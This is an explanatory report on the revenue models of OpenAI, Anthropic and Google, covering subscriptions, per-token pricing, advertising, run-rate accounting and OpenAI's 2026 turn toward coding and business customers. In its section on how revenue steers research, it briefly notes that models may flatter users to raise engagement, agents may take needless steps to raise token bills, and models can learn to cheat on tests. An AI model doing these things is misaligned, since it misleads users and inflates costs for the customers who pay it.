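# Consumer-led and enterprise-led strategies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

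## How AI labs earn money and how revenue can steer research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. In 2021 a group of its researchers, led by siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google develops its Gemini models mainly in its Google DeepMind unit.

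The three labs sell broadly similar models in different ways. OpenAI's strategy was consumer-led. It grew through ChatGPT, an app for individuals that had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches technology businesses. Anthropic's strategy is enterprise-led, since most of its income comes from businesses and software developers. Google put Gemini into products that people already used. These differences may affect what each lab researches, how hard it tries to bring users back, and which safety work it funds. This is hard to show, and a first step is to look at how each lab earns money.

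### The revenue streams

A flat subscription is a fixed monthly fee for use up to some limit. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and Anthropic's Max plans cost $100 or $200 and allow more use. Business seats work much the same way, except that an employer pays for each member of staff. Anthropic's standard team seat costs $20 a month if billed yearly, or $25 if billed monthly. According to Sacra, Anthropic's self-service plan for larger organizations requires at least 20 seats at $20 each and charges separately for model use.

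That additional charge is usage-based revenue, which rises with the amount of work the models do. Most of it comes through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. The lab measures use in tokens, which are fragments of text, and charges more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Anthropic's *Pricing* equates a token to about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, and lists Claude Opus 5.5, the company's model for long coding and office tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Much of this use now comes from agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. An agent fixing a bug may call the model many times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests, so a customer's bill can grow a great deal even if no more people use the product.

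Advertising lets a lab earn money from users who pay little or nothing. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in the United States to users of ChatGPT's free tier and its cheap Go tier. The ads appear as labeled cards below ChatGPT's answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives the cost of running those two tiers as its reason. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click.

Revenue from bundling is the hardest kind to identify in a company's accounts. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, Workspace office software, Android phone system and Chrome browser. If Gemini improves search, the gain may appear as advertising revenue, and if it makes Workspace more attractive, as subscription revenue. Google may not charge separately for the model, which makes it difficult to work out how much Gemini earns.

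### Run rate, recognized revenue and sales through cloud partners

News reports usually compare labs by run rate, or annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The simplest version is the past month's revenue times 12, the definition that Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati use in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 (364 days), then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported this formula from an unnamed source, in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced.

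Recognized revenue is what a company has earned in a period under accounting rules. For businesses growing as fast as these, it is far below the run rate. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, by Sacra's estimate, but recognized only about $4.6 billion that year. At the end of October 2026, its estimated run rate was $80 billion. It had brought in just under $17 billion in the most recent full quarter, equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year.

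A run rate also rests on the assumption that customers will keep buying at the present pace. This is fairly safe for year-long seat contracts but less so for usage-based sales. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company remains bound to pay for computing power, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (an S-1 is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public). In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls the income "repeatable but not necessarily contractual." Anthropic's accounts show $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognize at the end of September, equal to only about two months of sales at October's pace.

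The other distortion comes from sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which offer the labs' models to their own customers. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense (under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Accountants call this gross reporting. OpenAI reports certain partner sales net, recording only the share it keeps. Accounting rules permit either method, depending on whether the lab is the principal in the sale, with control over the customer relationship and responsibility for delivering the product, or an agent in someone else's sale. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers (*Anthropic and OpenAI's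 revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

OpenAI's run rate in the autumn of 2026 was either $50 billion or $70 billion, depending on the accounting method. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales for investors using Anthropic's method, gross reporting. By that measure, about two thirds of the $30 billion gap between Anthropic's $80 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion comes from the difference in method. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that its figure would fall by only 6 to 10 percent under net reporting. Gross reporting also makes a lab look both bigger and more dependent on business customers than net reporting would, because sales through cloud companies are nearly all to businesses and developers.

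### What extra use is worth

How people pay for a lab's product determines whether the lab gains when they use it more. The example below assumes, for simplicity, that each chat reply costs the lab 1 cent in computing. Real costs vary with the model and the length of the answer.

If a subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month asks for 500 more replies than last month, the lab spends another $5 and earns nothing extra. At 2,000 replies, computing costs use up the whole fee. The lab still wants subscribers to use the app, because someone who never opens it will sooner or later cancel, and someone who keeps hitting the limit may move up to a $100 plan. But a flat fee rewards the lab for getting subscribers to keep coming back, while long sessions only add to its costs.

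Suppose the same person uses a free version that shows one ad for every five replies. The trade news site PPC Land reported that OpenAI's ads were priced at about $60 per thousand views when the company announced them in January 2026. At that price, each view earns 6 cents and each reply earns 1.2 cents, slightly more than the reply costs. The 500 additional replies bring in $6 and use $5 of computing, so the company makes money from a longer conversation.

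The margin is thin, though, and the price fell to $25 within ten weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (CPM is the price of a thousand views). At $25, each reply earns half a cent and the same 500 replies lose $2.50.

These assumptions probably overstate both the computing cost of a reply and the number of ads shown. Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management studied the ads in October 2026 with sales data from 1,898 online shops. They put advertising income at about $1 per free user a year and the computing cost of serving that user at about $5, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. In mid-2025, ChatGPT handled some 2.5 billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users, or roughly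 1,300 messages per user a year. At that rate, $5 a year comes to about 0.4 cents per reply, less than the assumed cent. At $25 per thousand views, $1 a year corresponds to only 40 views, or about one ad for every 33 replies rather than the assumed one in five. These are rough averages that combine paying and free users, as well as countries that had ads and countries that did not yet have them. They suggest that in 2026 an average free user cost OpenAI more than advertisers paid for that user's attention. OpenAI's own projections for 2030 imply about $40 per free user, so the company evidently expects this to change.

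A lab that charges per click has less reason to want longer conversations in general and more reason to want conversations close to a purchase. Osmundson (2026) found in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers were paying $3 to $22 a click by September, while the largest publicly known account in Kaiser and Schulze's study paid $1.72. At $1.72 a click, about one ad in 34 has to get a click to cover the cost of five replies at a cent each. However, Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a click is worth only about $0.26 to a shop that wants the same return as on Google's search ads, and at that price one ad in five would need a click.

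The calculations so far treat each reply separately, but an ad shown today can also affect whether the user is still there next month. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. For each question from a user who does not subscribe, the lab either attaches an ad to the answer or leaves it out. Computing costs are the same either way, so they don't affect the decision. In the model, the best policy is to show the ad only when the immediate ad income, multiplied by the chance that the user reads the answer, exceeds the future value of a user who has had a better experience and may stay or subscribe. In the simulations, policies with many ads earn more at first but then lose users, and switching later to answers without ads does not fully reverse the losses.

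Part of that result follows from the model's assumption that exposure to ads drives people away. The assumption has some outside support. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that ChatGPT's unpaid referrals to shops fell by 6 to 8 percent where ads were introduced, although fewer referrals do not necessarily mean fewer users. OpenAI also acted in line with the model in December 2025, when it postponed its advertising work under an internal "code red" to focus on ChatGPT's core functions.

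Usage-based sales need no such balancing. If a company gives Claude Opus 5.5 a programming task that involves reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000, the input costs 80 cents and the output 40 cents at list prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens. Anthropic bills $1.20 for the task, and would bill $2.40 for twice the work. The original task would also cost $2.40 on Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5.2, at the prices of $8 and $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On average, part of the bill is profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending covers more than serving customers, so on average at most about 70 cents of every $1.20 in revenue went on computing to serve them.

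Customers can lower their bills in several ways. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, and it charges much less for text that the model has recently read. If 160,000 of the 200,000 input tokens were such repeats, the task would cost about 59 cents, excluding the fee for storing them. For the lab, usage has to grow enough to make up for lower prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Charging per token also rewards inefficiency, since a lab earns more for the same result when its model is wordy or its agent takes ten steps where four would do, at least until the customer notices.

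### Routes from revenue to research

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argued in February 2026 that the way companies cover their costs "will inevitably shape the systems themselves." Her claim that this is inevitable needs some support. Revenue can affect research only by changing what the people who train models measure, what resources they have, or what they fear. It could do so in at least five ways.

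Revenue steers research most directly through the metrics a company uses to judge its teams. A consumer business tracks engagement, such as how many people return each week and how long they stay, while a usage-based business tracks tokens and spending. These numbers can rise for good or bad reasons. People may return to a chat app because it helps them or because it flatters them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Token use may rise because agents finish more work or because they take more unnecessary steps. A team that has to raise the number by the end of the quarter may not look closely at why it rose.

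Products can also steer research through the feedback they produce. A chat app with hundreds of millions of users generates many engagement signals, such as thumbs-ups and return visits, and lets the lab run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model. These data record what people liked. A coding product also provides evidence that is closer to a record of what was correct, such as whether a program passes its tests, though a model can learn to cheat on tests too. Researchers tend to improve what they can measure easily, so a lab's existing customers may determine which qualities of a model improve fastest.

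Computing power is scarce, and labs must divide it between serving customers, training new models and research not tied to a product. Running its models cost OpenAI $8.4 billion in computing in 2025, and Sacra's profile of the company gives a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026. Free users take up capacity but bring in little revenue, so a consumer-led lab has a strong interest in small, efficient models. A lab that charges for every token faces a different pressure, because managers can calculate how much revenue it loses when chips go to research instead of customers. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 that it spent $5 billion on higher-cost short-term computing. In such a quarter, each chip that a safety team uses for an experiment could have served a paying customer.

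Legal liability can steer research because labs fear losses. Consumer apps deal directly with individuals, some of them young or unwell, and a harmed user or a grieving family can sue. Business customers are more likely to have lawyers who negotiate in advance which losses each party will bear. These differences would probably lead consumer-led labs to fund research on distress and dependence, and enterprise-led labs to fund research on leaks, sabotage and costly errors. Both kinds of lab also face larger risks. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance cover.

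Finally, large customers can ask a lab directly for what they want. A lab won't notice if one person cancels a $20 subscription, but Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it takes their demands seriously. Some business customers, for example, insist on zero data retention, meaning that the lab keeps neither their requests nor the model's replies. Anthropic normally keeps both for 30 days on its Fable models to monitor for misuse. To accommodate these customers, it has been developing a system that does this monitoring inside the customer's own infrastructure, a project that individual subscribers probably could not have prompted.

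Buyers most often ask for a lower bill. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* noted that some organizations had cut back because of token costs, and predicted that Anthropic would make its coding agent, Claude Code, cheaper to run rather than more capable. That prediction looks right about price but wrong about capability. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 came out at a price 20 percent below its predecessor's and scored far better on coding tests. Demand from buyers may steer research without forcing the trade-off between price and capability that outsiders expect.

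### Rival explanations

A match between a lab's revenue and its research is, by itself, weak evidence that the revenue steered the research. The influence may run the other way, because a lab that happens to be good at coding will end up selling to programmers. A third factor may also explain both, and four such factors come up often enough that each case has to be checked against them.

The founders' beliefs are the most serious of these for Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in part over ethical and safety concerns, according to Contrary Research, well before Anthropic had any customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority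 of the board. A special share gives 50.1 percent of the vote on most other shareholder matters to a company that the founders control. Founders with this much control can turn down income they disapprove of, so Anthropic's choice of revenue may itself be an effect of what they believe.

How far they would go is difficult to judge from a document written to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. He also finds that its business plan centers on AI that helps build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. That research priority comes more from a theory about where AI is going than from customer demand.

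A lab's staff may also shape its research. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk may prefer to work at a lab with a reputation for taking it seriously, while people who like building apps for a billion users may go elsewhere. Each group will then propose the projects it cares about, regardless of how the lab earns its money. Anthropic's employees also have some formal power, since by Mowshowitz's reading they and the founders can together overrule the trust. If a line of work ends after a few researchers leave but the lab's revenue hasn't changed, revenue was probably not what kept it going.

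Regulation and court cases can produce changes that look like commercial choices. A law on minors or data will most affect whichever lab has the most customers who are minors or holds the most customer data, so its effects can resemble those of the revenue model. Dates help to separate legal causes from commercial ones. If a lab adds a safeguard a few weeks after a lawsuit, without changing how it earns money, the lawsuit is the better explanation.

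Competition, by contrast, tends to make labs alike. Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that by August 2026 cost-conscious customers were also turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which pushed both American labs to release cheaper models. Competition also affects whether a lab carries ads. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, rivals move the cutoff toward answers without ads, because an annoyed user can switch freely to another chatbot. When two labs with different revenue make the same change in the same few months, competition is the simpler explanation. Cases in which they faced the same pressure and acted differently are more informative.

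## OpenAI: from a chat app toward coding and business customers

OpenAI sold to software developers before it had a consumer product. It opened an API in 2020 and released its first coding tool, Codex, in 2021, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*. Neither earned much at first, and the company took in only about $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. It released ChatGPT that November, and by late 2023 its annualized revenue was above $1.6 billion. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo attributed this to the app's growth in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*. When OpenAI turned toward coding and business customers in 2026, it was returning to the kind of customer it had started with, but it now also had more than 900 million other users to serve.

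### Users, subscribers and the cost of free use

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) notes that OpenAI had wanted a billion by the end of 2025. The company reached that number only around the end of July 2026. Growth then became much faster, and Press.pl's *OpenAI* put the number at about 1.2 billion in early October.

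These are OpenAI's own counts, and they are probably somewhat too high. The company acknowledges in a study that one person with several accounts, devices or browser cookies may be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. But an outside estimate supports the general scale. The market research firm Sensor Tower found in June 2026 that a billion people were using the app at least once a month, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

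Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In early December 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve weekly users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, cautions against comparing this with the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February, because only the new total includes business seats. Adding the roughly 9 million paying business users that OpenAI had in February gives a comparable total of about 59 million for that month, or one in fifteen weekly users.

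OpenAI's plans range from free to $500 a month, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. The standard Plus plan costs $20. The Go plan, which OpenAI first sold in India and extended worldwide in January 2026, costs $8 in the United States. Pro plans for heavy users cost $100, $200 or $500. Employers pay $20 to $25 a month for a standard business seat and $100 to $125 for a premium one, and they can buy credits when their staff use up the allowance. Those credits add usage-based revenue to what began as flat subscriptions.

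Paying users are profitable to serve. According to The Information, as reported in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025), OpenAI kept 70 cents of every dollar these users paid in October 2025 after the cost of running models for them, up from 52 cents at the end of 2024. Sacra puts the whole company's gross margin at only 33 percent, and free users probably account for much of the gap.

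The available figures allow a rough estimate of what free users cost. OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Upside. If running models for paying users took 30 to 48 percent of that, it cost $3.9 billion to $6.3 billion. OpenAI spent $8.4 billion that year on running its models to answer requests. That leaves $2.1 billion to $4.5 billion for free users, which is roughly a quarter to a half of the total, or about $3 to $6 for each of some 700 million people. The inputs come from separate leaks, so the result is only good to an order of magnitude, but it agrees with the $5 a year that Kaiser and Schulze estimated using a different method.

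### The change in revenue mix

OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $21.4 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). Consumers supplied about 60 percent and businesses about 40 percent. In April 2026, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026) that businesses supplied more than 40 percent of revenue and that she expected them to match consumers by the end of the year.

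Four months later, on August 14, finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders that business revenue had passed consumer revenue, according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The run rate had reached $40 billion. In July alone, total revenue had risen 20 percent and business revenue 32 percent. If the two sides were about equal by then, consumer revenue must have grown that month too, by around 10 percent.

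The autumn figures are harder to interpret. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* a gross run rate of almost $70 billion, or $50 billion on OpenAI's usual basis. Mills also reported that business revenue had more than doubled since July, and that the consumer side had added more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025.

Those two claims do not fit together on OpenAI's usual accounting. July's $40 billion implies a run rate of about $33 billion in June, with a little under half, or roughly $15 billion, from business. If business revenue then doubled to $30 billion, consumers would account for the other $20 billion of September's $50 billion total, only about $2 billion more than in June. In 2025 the consumer run rate had grown by more than $6 billion. The claims probably used the same inflated accounting as the $70 billion figure. On the usual accounting, the business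 share in September was probably between 50 and 60 percent.

Revenue growth then stopped, at least for a time. OpenAI finished November at roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its plan, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Insiders attributed this to customers not increasing their spending, and the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 models was part of the reason, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Income from businesses that pay by use depends more on how developers like a lab's latest model than income from $20 ChatGPT subscriptions, which people keep paying for even if they have never heard of GPT-6.2.

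### What a mass audience required of research

In OpenAI's first detailed public study of how people use ChatGPT, 73 percent of chats were unrelated to work, and people aged 18 to 25 accounted for nearly half of all chats. These users want quick answers to ordinary questions, which OpenAI needs to provide at almost no cost.

Small models are the main way to provide them. In October 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, cost developers $2 per million tokens it read and $10 per million it wrote, according to Sacra. OpenAI charged 10 cents and 50 cents for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60 in March 2023. OpenAI has also designed its own chip, Jalapeño, for running language models rather than training them.

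Free users are only part of the reason for this. Friar told shareholders that business customers had stopped encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible and now cared about "cost per unit of intelligence." She pointed to recent price cuts and to a new model that was 54 percent more efficient at coding tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model, was one of the first models to run on test versions of Jalapeño. Free users and business customers both want cheap, fast models, so OpenAI would have worked on them under either strategy.

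Automatic model selection is a better example of research that followed from the consumer business. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users chose a model from a menu, and few free users used a reasoning model, the slower kind that works through a problem before answering. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model, depending on the question's type and difficulty. OpenAI trained the router partly on user behavior, such as when people switched models by hand. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced within days that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers.

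Automatic routing gave many people better answers, but reasoning models write far more tokens, and OpenAI bears the cost of those tokens for free users. Subscribers also complained about losing the old model menu and the warmer manner of an older model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored both for paying users. In December 2025 it switched off automatic routing for the free and Go tiers and made the fast model their default. A lab that bills by the token needs such a router much less, because its customers pick a model and pay for the one they choose. OpenAI still aims to spare ChatGPT users such choices. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said that OpenAI planned to merge ChatGPT's separate modes for chat and work so that users would not have to switch between them.

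The same audience gave OpenAI reasons to work on how ChatGPT behaves over months of use. ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, files and connected accounts to personalize an answer, and a feature called memory sources shows which of them it used and lets the user correct or delete them. By Fry's count, 250 million people a week, about one user in five, dictate or speak to ChatGPT, and users create 1.5 billion images a week. OpenAI also sells voice and image models to developers, so work that began with consumers in mind, with the exception of video, has found business buyers too.

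### The turn of March 2026

OpenAI previewed its video model, Sora, in February 2024 and turned it into an app with a TikTok-like social feed in September 2025. The app reached first place in Apple's App Store, but its daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half, while it lost roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. With fewer than 500,000 daily users, that is a loss of more than $2 per user per day, whereas an average free ChatGPT user cost OpenAI about $2 over five months.

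Sora was one of many projects. Tech Brew also lists the Atlas web browser, shopping tools, ChatGPT Health, a planned "adult mode", consumer devices and possibly humanoid robots. The Quartz article *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that former employees described a confusing period when computing power moved unpredictably between teams. The Sora group was part of the research organization rather than the product one, which made it harder to tell whether Sora was an experiment or a business.

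Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing ground with companies. Its models' output for business customers was almost flat from October to December 2025, according to one of its own charts (Fortune, 2026), while Anthropic's Claude Code was spreading through large firms. Axios' *The AI spending flip* reports data on first-time buyers of AI tools from Ramp, which handles spending for many American businesses. In early December, OpenAI received 60 percent of what these buyers spent on the two labs, but by March more than 73 percent was going to Anthropic.

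OpenAI began to respond before it announced any change of strategy. Business use of its models rose steeply from January. In February it hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular agent software OpenClaw, and arranged for four large consulting firms to help their clients adopt its agents. By mid-March more than two million people a week were using Codex, roughly four times as many as in January.

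At a company-wide meeting in March, Fidji Simo, the CEO of applications, told staff that OpenAI had to get productivity right, above all for business customers. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Simo's own background was in consumer products, as she had previously run the Facebook app and the grocery service Instacart. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were already working out which projects mattered less.

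At the time of Simo's speech, OpenAI still planned to build video into ChatGPT. The following week it announced that it would close Sora and that ChatGPT would not generate video, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. The Sora team had proposed training a new video model for ChatGPT, but the company decided it would cost too much. The decision also ended a partnership with Disney, which had planned to license its characters to OpenAI and invest up to $1 billion. The app closed to users on April 26, and developers kept access until September 24.

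On the same day, OpenAI withdrew from in-chat checkout, which had let people buy products without leaving a conversation. ChatGPT would help them browse instead. eMarketer's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools* notes that OpenAI had already brought in outside companies to support the checkouts. This may have been a sign that payments were harder to handle than expected. OpenAI also planned to combine Atlas, Codex and ChatGPT in one desktop application instead of keeping the browser separate.

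Even before the announcement, OpenAI had moved Sora's processors to a new model, code-named Spud, which powers coding and business products. Sora's researchers went to longer-term projects such as robotics and world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. Neither had many paying customers, and Tech Brew had included robots in its list of side quests a week earlier. If OpenAI had considered only near-term revenue, it would have moved some of the researchers to Codex. It evidently valued the research behind Sora more than the product, and it may also have hoped to keep specialists who had little interest in writing coding agents.

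The strategy continued after Simo went on medical leave in early April. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over the product organization, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, and by November he was also responsible for sales and computing. Dresser left in August. The coding and work products kept growing, reaching 20 million weekly users by mid-August.

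### How much revenue explains

Consumers still supplied most of OpenAI's income in March 2026, but ordinary growth in subscriptions would not have been enough to meet its revenue goal and spending commitments. OpenAI turned toward coding to win revenue it was missing out on. It was aiming for $280 billion in revenue in 2030, more than ten times its run rate at the time, according to The Next Web. It had also committed around $600 billion to data centers and missed its first-quarter revenue target, as The Decoder reports.

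The effect of expected revenue is hard to separate from that of competition, but OpenAI's two "code reds" suggest that competition mattered a great deal. In December 2025, after Google's latest Gemini model had topped the leaderboards, OpenAI declared the first and prioritized ChatGPT's core functions. In March, Simo spoke of another code red, this time over Anthropic, and OpenAI moved resources to coding. Its sources of revenue had hardly changed in between, and each time it responded to the rival that seemed most dangerous. OpenAI still faced pressure in the consumer market, where Gemini's share of daily chatbot users had grown from 9 to 25 percent in six months, according to an estimate cited by eMarketer. Better revenue prospects are a plausible reason it chose to respond to Anthropic first.

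OpenAI had to choose between products because it was short of computing power. Its capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures from Friar in LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Its year-end annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. The ratio partly reflects revenue paying for chips rather than chips generating revenue. Still, a company that sees such a steady ratio will be reluctant to leave chips with a product that loses money. OpenAI gave Sora's processors to Spud because of the prospect of revenue.

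The savings were modest, however. A loss of $1 million a day is $365 million a year, less than 3 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on running its models in 2026. Closing Sora immediately freed some computing capacity and spared OpenAI the cost of training a successor, but it could not have solved a general shortage. The closure also showed staff that OpenAI was serious about its new priorities.

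Legal risk is a weaker explanation. It probably made Sora easier to give up without being the reason for the decision. Celebrity estates and deepfake experts had complained about Sora, and Axios argued that closing it removed a category of copyright and safety risk. But the dates do not suggest an emergency, since OpenAI left the app open for a month and let developers use the model for six. OpenAI also kept its more serious legal risk, since the lawsuits from families concern ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and it was still preparing the adult mode in the week of Simo's speech.

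The planned share offering is harder to dismiss as a cause. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on June 8, less than three months after the turn, and business contracts would appeal to investors more than an unprofitable video app. But OpenAI kept pushing into business sales after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, and advertising, which Axios described as another way to impress investors, is consumer revenue. Investors wanted growth and could have accepted it from either consumers or businesses, so the offering may have affected the timing of the turn more than its direction.

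### Dots, the device and the continuing consumer business

OpenAI kept pursuing consumers after March. It bought a talk show, TBPN, weeks after the speech about side quests. By August, its advertising business was approaching a $1 billion run rate. ChatGPT added users faster after the shift than in the months before it.

This may be consistent with the new strategy if the consumer app serves as a sales channel. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, predicted in March that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly serve "as a funnel to enterprise." Dresser similarly argued in April that companies can introduce ChatGPT more easily because 900 million people use it every week and employees already know how to work with it. This probably explains why OpenAI is willing to serve so many users who pay nothing, but it does less to explain why the company offers products that have little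 to do with work.

The planned device is one of these. OpenAI is developing it with Jony Ive, formerly Apple's head of design. It was on the list of side quests, but Altman seemed to confirm in March that OpenAI was keeping its hardware plans. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said early in the year that OpenAI was on track to show the device in the second half of 2026, and according to court filings it will not ship before February 2027. Hardware takes years to develop, so a device begun before OpenAI turned toward coding and business customers is weaker evidence of its present priorities than a product launched afterward.

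Dots, launched in September 2026, is such a product. Its personal agents run on a computer in the cloud, work across a user's connected applications and continue after the user closes the chat. OpenAI first limited them to Pro subscribers and some business plans, as Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) reports, and opened them to Plus subscribers on December 2. Dots is a consumer product, but like the coding agents it has to plan long tasks, use tools and recover from mistakes, so research for one side of the business helps the other.

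With Dots, OpenAI also returned to payments. In November it began a limited release of ChatGPT Wallet for adult Pro subscribers in the United States, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. An agent proposes a purchase, and the user approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then supplies substitute payment details, so the agent never receives the real card number. The shop handles pricing, delivery and returns, so OpenAI has less to manage than if it ran the sale itself.

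Dots are hard to offer profitably at $20 a month. An agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $30 on GPT-6.1 Sol at developer prices, more than the monthly fee. The same work would cost $1.50 on GPT-6 Luna. List prices are higher than OpenAI's own costs, and text that the model has recently read is much cheaper, but a busy agent could still use up a Plus subscription within days. To offer such agents to tens of millions of subscribers, OpenAI needs small models that can do most of the work, or limits strict enough to push heavy users onto more expensive plans.

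## Anthropic: usage-based sales to businesses and developers

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, when ChatGPT already had a mass audience. It took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's share prospectus. Businesses and developers supplied most of that growth, mainly through usage-based sales.

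### Why Anthropic turned to businesses

A small lab could hardly have afforded OpenAI's approach of serving many free users. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, according to Sacra. If a free user had cost about $5 a year to serve, as Kaiser and Schulze estimated for ChatGPT in 2026, 100 million free users would have cost $500 million a year, or twelve times Anthropic's 2023 revenue. Business customers paid for their usage from the start. Many already bought computing from Amazon or Google, so Anthropic could reach them through those companies without a well-known app.

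Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has presented Anthropic's focus on businesses as protection from the pressures of the consumer market. In December 2025, days after OpenAI declared its code red over Google, he told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that Anthropic did not need one because it concentrated on businesses. He described this advantage after the strategy had already worked, so his remarks are weak evidence of why Anthropic adopted it.

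Anthropic argues in its prospectus that businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If so, the founders' beliefs helped sell the product, but those beliefs did not require the company to sell to businesses. Anthropic's stated legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which a company could also pursue with a consumer app.

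The strategy had given Anthropic a strong position by the time it filed to go public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, and attributed this lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers.

### Claude Code and Cowork

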